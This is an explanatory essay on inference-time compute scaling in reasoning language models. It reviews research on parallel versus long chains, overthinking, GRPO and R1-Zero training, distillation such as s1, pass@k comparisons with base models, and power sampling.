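Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. An independent attempt gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. On average, the model would need 1,024 attempts, or about 10,000 steps, to produce one correct solution. Now suppose the model detects a wrong step as soon as it writes it and tries that step again. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 20 steps, including retries.

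The entire saving comes from detecting errors. A model that never detects its errors gains nothing from a longer chain, while independent samples would at least let it start over.

Parallel samples are faster than a single long chain with the same total number of tokens. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) counts total tokens, which measure compute, separately from sequential tokens, which set the minimum waiting time. Eight parallel chains of 1,000 tokens each use 8,000 total tokens but only 1,000 sequential tokens. A single chain of 8,000 tokens uses 8,000 of both, so it takes eight times as long. Brown says parallel methods respond sooner but use compute less efficiently.

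The benefit of parallel attempts depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that splitting a fixed inference budget into parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests. It helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent computer environment, presumably because starting over discards useful work.

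Developers can also combine the methods. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, tested longer chains, parallel samples and repeated revision on Olympiad problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each method raised accuracy up to a limit, and a combination raised it further. In the combination, the model writes five solutions, picks the best, and starts the next round with that solution and one of the rejected ones as input.

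### From seconds to weeks

In his lecture, Brown describes how long successive systems have worked: seconds for o1, minutes for its successor o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and days or weeks for today's scaffolds. A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries information from one call to the next. In a June interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can work for weeks in a reasonable scaffold before its scores level off on some benchmarks. He had not run it for that long on his own test task, building a poker program, but he mentions other users' runs of more than a week.

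The later entries in this history involve more than a longer chain of thought. Yu and colleagues note that even the most advanced commercial systems can hold fewer than a million tokens of context. To get past such limits, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A week of work by an agent is therefore a series of chains linked by summaries, with some of the time spent running tools. Comparing that week with a few seconds of o1 also means comparing different models and methods.

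Tests that vary the token budget for one model are more informative. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled human would take. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The newest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

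McFadyen and colleagues looked at other subjects and raised the budget well above what evaluators typically use. The table shows average gains across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
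| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results are weak evidence about the value of inference compute, because the typical budgets were already large and the increases small. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence against calling inference compute a general way to improve performance, because raising the budget more than 600-fold produced almost no gain. AISI's explanation, which is close to Brown's own test, is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

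The scoring rule behind these figures was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Using more tokens could therefore never lower a score, even if the model later abandoned a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it was not. Nearly half of the larger gain depended on an outside checker, which Brown's general method is supposed to work without.

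### Thinking past the stopping point

Accuracy can fall when an experimenter makes a model think for longer and scores only its final answer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They extended the models' thinking with the "Wait" method of Muennighoff and colleagues, and tested each model on GSM8K, the 2024 AIME and 500 problems from MATH.

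Accuracy rose and then fell in all nine cases. In one, it went from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then down to 70.3% at about 16,000. The lowest budgets came from capping the model's thinking, so part of the initial rise may come from letting it finish, but capping doesn't explain the later fall. Splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one chain.

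Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model. The possible answers lie along a line, the model's answers form a bell curve, and the reward forms another bell curve around the right answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and s is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

e^(−d²/2s) / √(2πs).

This increases until s equals d² and then decreases. Spreading the answers out puts more of them near the right one at first, but too much spread leaves fewer there. In one of the three models, the researchers found that the answers did become more varied as thinking continued.

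They conclude that the early gains are an illusion, produced by variance rather than better reasoning. That seems too strong. A higher chance of a right answer is useful whatever produces it, and the toy model gives credit for near misses, whereas AIME gives none. The experiment shows that extra tokens alone are not enough. But these models were ready to stop, so it doesn't show what happens when training has led a model to write longer chains.

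The point at which accuracy starts to fall also depends on how the model uses its earlier text. As a model writes, it uses stored information about every previous token. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept this information only for the question, the first attempt and the shortest later revision. They chose the shortest because models tend to write more when they are having trouble recovering from a mistake. On two of the models that Ghosal and colleagues had used, average accuracy over five reasoning tasks stayed stable as the number of revisions grew, and exceeded the best result from just adding "Wait". The weights did not change, so training alone does not determine the usable range. But the method hides most of the chain from the model, so it is closer to repeated revision than to one long argument.

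### Facts the model does not have

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested Brown's Bhutan example on a large scale. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions from three benchmarks, without search tools, and varied how long the models thought. For most of the models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens for almost the same score. Raising GPT-5's effort setting from low to medium added 3 to 5 points on one benchmark, which also requires combining several facts, but raising it to high added nothing more.

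Several models also gave more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini went from about 300 thinking tokens to 3,300, the share of questions it answered wrongly on one benchmark rose by over 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one chain of thought, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 and invented supporting details.

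Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit. If a model's weights contain no information about a fact, and the model can't consult anything else, no procedure for sampling or extending its text can add any. For a fact with m equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

1 − (I + log 2) / log m,

where I is the information that the model has about the answer. Take a birthday, with 365 possibilities. If I is zero, the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (The true figure for blind guessing is 99.7%, so the bound is loose.)

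The limit disappears when the model can look things up. On a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with a search tool rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as its thinking increased, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens. Brown accepts the point about facts. He also says in the No Priors interview that the models could make his poker algorithms run far faster but could not invent a better one, even with a lot of time. Missing information does not explain that limit as easily, since the models could read the published work.

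### How far the view depends on training

Agarwal and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the usable range differs between models. They generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on three AIME papers and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then split each model's chains at its median length and compared short and long chains on the same problems. On easier problems, short chains were more accurate for every model. The harder half gave these results:

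| Model | Accuracy of short chains | Accuracy of long chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 58% |
| DAPO-32B | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 51% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Chat (not a reasoning model) | 12% | 6% |

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm explains the difference. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, originally divided each answer's effect on training by its length. Each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer therefore received a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer, so training did less to discourage long wrong answers. The researchers report that Qwen3, which gained most from long chains, was trained with a different algorithm, GSPO.

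The data do not establish that explanation. R1-32B learned by imitating R1, yet the study puts it in the opposite group because of a difference of one percentage point. DAPO's designers meant to reduce GRPO's length bias, and their model shows no benefit from long chains either. The models also differ in size, data and permitted length. Each model determined the length of its own chains, so a long chain may be a sign that the model was already having difficulty with the problem. The study does show that a longer chain can go with much higher accuracy in one model and much lower accuracy in another.

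Newer models also tend to benefit from larger inference budgets than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on FrontierMath with the same scaffold and prompts. The two oldest levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. The test had only 12 problems, though, and successive models differ in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

Brown's comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows most clearly that the usefulness of inference compute depends on training. He says that a budget of $10 million would have got little more out of GPT-3 than $10. Anyone could have asked GPT-3 to keep writing, so if more text were enough to make inference compute useful, it would have worked for GPT-3 too. Text was already a general way to spend inference compute, but later models had to learn to use it.

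Brown's view therefore requires the part of the training claim that says training extended the usable range. It doesn't require that training made models more accurate at a small, fixed budget, and it doesn't attribute the extension to reinforcement learning alone. Brown told Latent Space that a model needs enough ability from pretraining before extra thinking helps, and that reasoning training on the earlier, weaker GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing. But his colleague Ilge Akkaya described the o1 models as "trained with RL to be able to think". The step from GPT-3 to o1 included both better pretraining and the new reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much each extended the range. That requires comparing one base model before and after reinforcement learning.

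## The view that reinforcement-learning training was the new ingredient

DeepSeek published a comparison of this kind in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained one version, R1-Zero, with RL alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and using no worked examples. R1-Zero is the best public evidence for the view that reasoning models were new because of their training.

OpenAI had described o1 in those terms from the start, writing in its announcement that the model learns through RL to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one isn't working. On this view, anyone could already buy more inference compute, but ordinary models couldn't use it well. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. But OpenAI kept o1's base model and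 algorithm private, so outsiders could not tell how much of that difference came from RL.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls pure reinforcement learning DeepSeek's major innovation. But developers had already used reinforcement learning on chatbots for years, and a 2022 method called STaR trained models on their own chains of thought when these had led to right answers. DeepSeek claims that a right-or-wrong reward, applied to a strong base model for long enough, makes the model reason at length without any examples to copy. The company also tried more elaborate methods, including a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's. That search ran into trouble because text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and because DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to judge unfinished answers.

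### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores a group of answers to the same question, turns each score into an advantage relative to the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers.

In a hypothetical group of four answers, each answer contains a first attempt at the problem, after which the model either stops or checks its work.

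| Answer | After the first attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Stops | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Stops | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Checks and fixes a slip | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the algorithm rewards answer 1 for stopping, even though stopping failed in two cases out of three.

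To see what the update does, suppose that the choice between stopping and checking is the only thing training can change, and that the model checks with probability p = 0.25. Training works on the log-odds of checking, log(p/(1 − p)), which start at −1.10. An answer that checked pushes the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and an answer that stopped pushes them by its advantage times −p. The four pushes are −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and +0.75, and their average is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise to −0.85 and the chance of checking rises from 25% to 30%. Half of the total push comes from the two wrong answers. (DeepSeek's step size was 0.000003, and each step changes the probabilities of all the tokens at once.)

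The full objective has two safeguards. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D,

averaged over the group. A is the advantage, and r is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping limits r to a range around 1, so that a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen far enough. This is useful because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, by the last of which the weights had already moved. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model could move a long way from where it began.

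GRPO is probably not essential. DeepSeek found that an older algorithm, PPO, came close to GRPO on the MATH problems after careful tuning. PPO does have drawbacks. It trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is hard with long chains because the model may later contradict what it has written. It also applies a penalty at every token for departing from the reference model, which may discourage long answers.

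### R1-Zero before and after

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, and the model generated about 5.3 million answers in total. Its single-answer score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its majority-vote score at the end was 86.7%. These figures appear in the revised paper and in the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave a single-answer score of 71.0%. DeepSeek plots average answer length as a steadily rising curve but does not state the starting and final values, and it reports the majority-vote score only for the end of training.

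Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

R1-Zero's training run also mixes the two kinds of scaling, and OpenAI's left-hand chart may conceal similar mixing. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut off answers at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the rise on the training curve therefore comes from a larger token budget. The model also had to be able to use the extra tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that smaller models could not. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers got longer but repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

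DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the chains and found five to seven times as many as at the start. This is weaker evidence of a new habit than it looks, because an answer ten times as long would contain about ten times as many of these words even if nothing else had changed. Stronger evidence is that "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

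One possible objection is that R1-Zero learned to reason from the output of other reasoning models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in the base model's pretraining, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test the objection, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So RL can produce a gain without any reasoning model to copy from, although this gain is far smaller than R1-Zero's. The result also shows that size alone did not determine which models could learn from RL, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialised in mathematics, was as small as one of the models that had failed.

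### Why rewarding the answer can lengthen the chain

The four-answer example shows how length, checking and backtracking can grow although the reward ignores them. Averaged over many answers, the push on the log-odds of checking is

p(1 − p)(a − b)/s,

where a is the success rate of answers that check, b is the success rate of answers that stop, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − 1/3)/0.5, or 0.25 again. If checking makes a right answer more likely, a is greater than b and the habit grows. The model then faces the same choice at the end of the check, and if a second check also helps, training encourages that too. If checking makes no difference, a equals b and there is no push on average. There is also no push if p is zero, so RL of this kind can only strengthen a habit that the model already shows now and then, which is one source of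 the dispute over whether RL adds ability or draws it out.

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same condition with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a language model makes up to k guesses in one chain, each guess is wrong with probability f, and the language model always recognises a right one. It fails with probability f^k. If f is 0.8, one guess succeeds 20% of the time and ten guesses succeed 89% of the time. Training can improve the result by lowering f, which means better guesses, or by raising k, which means longer chains. Raising k is useless if the language model can't tell a right guess from a wrong one. Noam Brown's gap in difficulty between finding and checking an answer is therefore a condition for training to lengthen chains, as well as for long chains to help.

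They tested the condition with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. One was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The model was much better at checking such equations than at finding them. During RL, its chains grew longer and its accuracy rose with the token limit, and the trained model kept improving at 8 to 16 times its training length. The other task was multiplying long numbers, where the model rarely checked its work. Its chains did not grow steadily during RL, and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by 2% at most. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications in which another model had checked the intermediate steps. After that, RL lengthened the chains on this task too, and extra tokens began to help.

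Setlur and colleagues attribute much of the lengthening to wrong answers. When an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens, including the marker that ends it. Other tokens become more likely as a result, and in a model that sometimes checks its work, part of the probability goes to continuing with a word like "Wait". To test this, they ran GRPO without the negative updates, so the model learned only from right answers. In Countdown, the length of the chains and the number of attempts in each levelled off, and the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO. Its choice of next token also became less varied. The researchers note that learning only from right answers is close to what STaR does, so the comparison gives some idea of what DeepSeek's kind of RL added to the older method.

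The original GRPO penalised long wrong answers too lightly, which may have contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's chains. But RL can lengthen chains without this bias. Setlur and colleagues used a version of GRPO that gives every token equal weight, and the chains still grew on Countdown.

RL does not always lead to longer answers either. In a simulation by the same team, a very simple model chose among 100 possible guesses and could stop at any time. GRPO first raised the average number of guesses from 15 to 45. Once the model had found the right guess often enough, it learned to make that guess straight away, and its answers became shorter again.

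### Past the training length

Most open models do not keep improving when they get more tokens than they had in training, although one might expect them to if RL teaches a model to search for an answer. Setlur and colleagues gave several of these models up to 32,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, roughly 1.5 to 2 times their training length. Accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. For these models, then, training had extended the usable range only to about the training length.

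The training limit could be too short or too long. The team trained copies of a model on easy mathematics problems with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The copy with the 4,000-token limit did best at 4,000 tokens but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000, because training had penalised every chain that needed more than 4,000 tokens to succeed. The copy with the 16,000-token limit was hard to train, because a single right-or-wrong score gives very little information about which of 16,000 tokens mattered. At 16,000 tokens, it did worse than the copy with the 8,000-token limit. Training on hard problems with an 8,000-token limit taught the model to commit to an answer too early.

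The recipe that gives *e3* its name therefore starts with easy problems at 8,000 tokens and moves to harder ones at 16,000. It raised the single-answer score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that could already reason at length, from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME and from 22.2% to 24.7% on another contest, HMMT. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its longest training limit. It also used the extra tokens better when left alone than when the researchers added "Wait" to its chains, as Muennighoff and colleagues had done. This is good evidence that the choice of RL recipe affects the usable range. It is weaker evidence of open-ended thinking, since one doubling on a small model is far short of the million-token budgets of current systems.

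Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that ordinary RL has trouble reaching long chains because a model can learn only from chains it writes, and it rarely writes long ones. If a model has at least a 0.1% chance of stopping after every token, at most 37% of its chains will reach 1,000 tokens, and at most about one in 22,000 will reach 10,000. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, length and accuracy levelled off together. With GSPO, the newer algorithm behind Qwen3, length kept growing, but slowly. Under both algorithms, a growing share of each chain consisted of word sequences the model had already used.

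Their remedy is to reward length directly, but only when the model answers incorrectly. Each problem has a target length, equal to the length of the model's answer before training plus a fixed amount. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses points in proportion to the shortfall, while a correct answer receives no length penalty. For example, if the original answer had 2,000 tokens and the fixed amount is 1,000, the target is 3,000 tokens. A wrong answer of 1,800 tokens is then penalized for being 1,200 tokens short, but one of 3,500 tokens receives no length penalty. A second penalty applies when the model repeats itself too much, since it could otherwise reach the target by padding.

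This improved results over GRPO and GSPO alone by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others. These gains are modest, but they bear on DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, which presents the growth of the model's reasoning chains as emerging without any encouragement. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this growth depends on the base model and the algorithm, and that it can stall well before longer chains stop being useful.

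### The objection from imitation

The main objection to this view is that a model can learn to reason at length without any RL of its own. The best-known case is s1, a project in which Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a chain of thought from a reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the chains. With "Wait" added at the end of its chains, the model scored 57% on the 2024 AIME, about 12 points above the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview, an early release of o1. That was its largest lead over o1-preview on competition mathematics, a relative improvement of 27%.

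DeepSeek's own experiments strengthen the objection. It trained the base version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL, and separately trained it to imitate 800,000 samples, most of them R1's solutions to reasoning problems. Training one model to imitate another's output is known as distillation. Here are the scores next to s1's, without "Wait":

| Training of the 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024, single answer |
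|---|---|
| RL, more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Imitation of 1,000 chains (s1) | 50% |
| Imitation of 800,000 samples (R1 distillation) | 72.6% |

Training on a thousand examples, as s1 did, worked about as well as a long RL run, and training on a large set of examples worked far better. s1 started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may have helped it slightly. RL is therefore not the only way to teach a model the habit.

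*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* examines how much of s1's success came from inference scaling, comparing s1 on the 2024 AIME with four other models, two of which had never been trained on long chains. It finds that s1's curve rises mostly at the low end, where the experimenter cuts the model off and demands an answer. Every model that could be limited this way produced a similar curve, including the two not trained on long chains, so the shape of the curve shows little about whether a model can reason. Those two models began to lose right answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, but s1 could lose two-thirds of its text and still be right on some problems, probably because long chains often repeat work after reaching the answer.

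At the high end, "Wait" did very little. When the experimenter added it to the other four models' answers, the final answer stayed the same in 70% to 99% of cases. The model distilled from R1 scored 77.8% with no "Wait", with one and with two. After the fourth "Wait", s1's score went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Each problem on the 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points, so the two extra right answers in s1's original result are weak evidence.

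The same analysis gives the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a score of 13.3%. Training the model to imitate 1,000 examples therefore added about 37 points, and appending "Wait" added 7. Most of the improvement came from changing the weights, although s1's title calls the method "test-time scaling". The training also made the model write much longer chains, so the 37 points again combine the effects of training and extra tokens.

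*It's Not That Simple* contrasts s1 with R1-Zero, which it says learned to scale up its compute naturally and so surpassed its earlier peak. The contrast fairly describes what each method achieves, but the two curves measure different things. The points on s1's curve show the same model under different limits, while those on R1-Zero's curve show different models from successive stages of training. By treating both as test-time scaling, the paper also conflates the two claims.

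### Where the examples came from

Defenders of RL reply that RL had to discover the chains of reasoning that s1 and the distilled models then imitated with less effort. *It's Not That Simple* describes the source of s1's examples, a Google Gemini model, as "o1-like", and Hariri and colleagues note that a later version, s1.1, used chains from DeepSeek-R1 instead. R1 learned partly from R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek adds that people could not easily have supplied such examples, because human-written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that went into them.

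The evidence that RL was in fact the new ingredient is convincing, at least for the models whose training is public. It doesn't show that RL was the only method that could have worked. None of these experiments trained a model on 1,000 long chains of reasoning written by patient people, with false starts included, and it is quite possible that this would have worked too.

DeepSeek's development of R1 offers a more direct comparison, because it used the same base model as R1-Zero. The company first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct chains, cleaned up to be readable. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 59.0%, from the 15.6% measured at the start of R1-Zero's training. Imitation alone thus produced most of the improvement, but the model still scored well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL then closed much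 of the gap, raising the score to 74.0%. The multiplication experiment in *e3* fits the same pattern, since imitation gave the model a habit of checking and RL then made it check more often.

The reply does not explain how so little training could have had such an effect. A thousand examples is a tiny amount for a model pretrained on trillions of words, and they probably did not teach it new mathematics. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis by one of s1's authors, treats pretraining as the foundation of the capability. If that is right for imitation, it may be right for RL too, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts may mainly have trained it when to use abilities that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had.

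## The view that the base model already had the ability

If R1-Zero's training mainly taught it when to use abilities that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had, the base model should solve many of the same problems, only less often. On this view, RL makes correct answers more likely without adding many new ones, and a user could replace much of the training with inference compute by sampling more answers from the base model.

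The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and several papers in 2026 tested its result or tried to explain it.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO, the RL algorithm behind R1. They sampled many answers of up to 16,384 tokens from each model and plotted pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with images. On one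 benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold at once.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Average accuracy has gone up sixfold, but the model can no longer solve problem B. In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

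Some right answers in a large sample could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, the grade-school set. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Luck is a bigger worry on AIME, where random guessing would score 23% at pass@256. There the base model had a sound chain for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the RL model for four of six.

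They also tested whether the base model might have written the RL model's solutions. For this they used perplexity, which is

e^(−average log-probability per token),

so text that a model finds predictable has a low perplexity. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had perplexities, under the base model, at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. This is thin evidence. Two problems are very few, and low perplexity does not make any particular answer likely. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79. The test shows that the RL model writes in a way that comes easily to the base model, but the base model might still miss the decisive step in a few hundred attempts.

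Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities set the limit for current RL methods. They tried six RL algorithms, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, still far from that limit. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's outputs had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. The researchers leave open whether much more RL would also overtake the base model.

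If this view is right, a narrower version of the training claim still holds. RL raises accuracy when the model draws few samples per problem, but the trained model gains less from each additional sample than the base model does, and the base model eventually overtakes it.

### An answer somewhere in 256 attempts

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to judge its practical usefulness. The difference between the two is large in data from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after GRPO training on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

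| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| At least one of 16 right | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| At least one of 256 right (separate run) | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Sixteen answers from the base model beat one answer from the RL model if a perfect checker selects among them, but lose if a vote does, even though they use about eight times as many tokens. The models perform equally well at 256 attempts, but without a checker, the user still has to choose among 256 candidate answers.

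Extra sampling can replace RL training where a reliable verifier exists, as it does for some programming tasks. On questions without a verifier, the RL model's higher pass@1 is a practical gain even if the base model could have produced all the same correct answers.

### Sharpening the base model without training

Power sampling is an attempt to get that gain without a verifier. Karan and Du (2025) reasoned in *Reasoning with Sampling* that if RL only makes a model's likelier answers even more likely, a sampling procedure should be able to do the same. They aim to sample each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is its probability under the base model and α is usually 4. At that value, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

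Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that makes a model favour its likeliest next tokens, does not achieve this. Suppose a model writes only two-token answers, with probabilities of 40% for "ab", 30% for "ba" and 30% for "bb". The first token is "b" 60% of the time. Raising the next-token probabilities to the fourth power increases this to 84%, so the model usually starts with "b" and then writes one of the two less likely answers. Power sampling applies the exponent to whole answers, giving weights of 0.4⁴ for "ab" and 0.3⁴ for each of the others, so it produces "ab" 61% of the time. The method favours a token that leads to one very likely continuation over a token that leads to many unlikely ones.

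Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible long answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result by trial and revision. They divide an answer of up to 3,072 tokens into 16 blocks of 192.

1. The model writes the next block at a low temperature.
2. The procedure picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The procedure compares the old and new versions. It accepts the new one with probability min(1, R), where R is the ratio of their values of p^α, corrected for how easily the rewriting step produces each version. Leaving the correction aside, a rewrite that is half as likely as the old text has a 1 in 16 chance of acceptance.
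4. After ten such rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

The weights never change and accuracy rises with the number of rewrites, so this is inference scaling in the strict sense. These scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
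| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Karan and Du claim that power sampling matches RL without training, data or a verifier. It nearly does on these benchmarks, but 19 of the 25 points it gains on MATH come from lowering the temperature, which needs no extra compute. Its largest lead over RL is 59.8 points, on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, but the RL run in that comparison, which used GRPO, had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

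The answers were also short. On MATH, they averaged 600 tokens for the base model, 671 after GRPO and 679 with power sampling. Matching this RL model is therefore a long way from matching R1-Zero, whose chains ran to thousands of tokens. Long chains are harder for the method as well, because its cost relative to ordinary sampling is about

(rewrites per block × answer length) / (4 × block size).

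The 679 tokens are 8.8 times the usual number, and 6,500 tokens with the same settings would be about 85 times.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster version, which generates many candidate answers in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the target distribution. A candidate loses weight when it passes through text where the model is very unsure of the next token. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the procedure copies them and drops the rest. On MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. The original method scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long. These figures compare running time rather than compute, since the hardware still processes every candidate.

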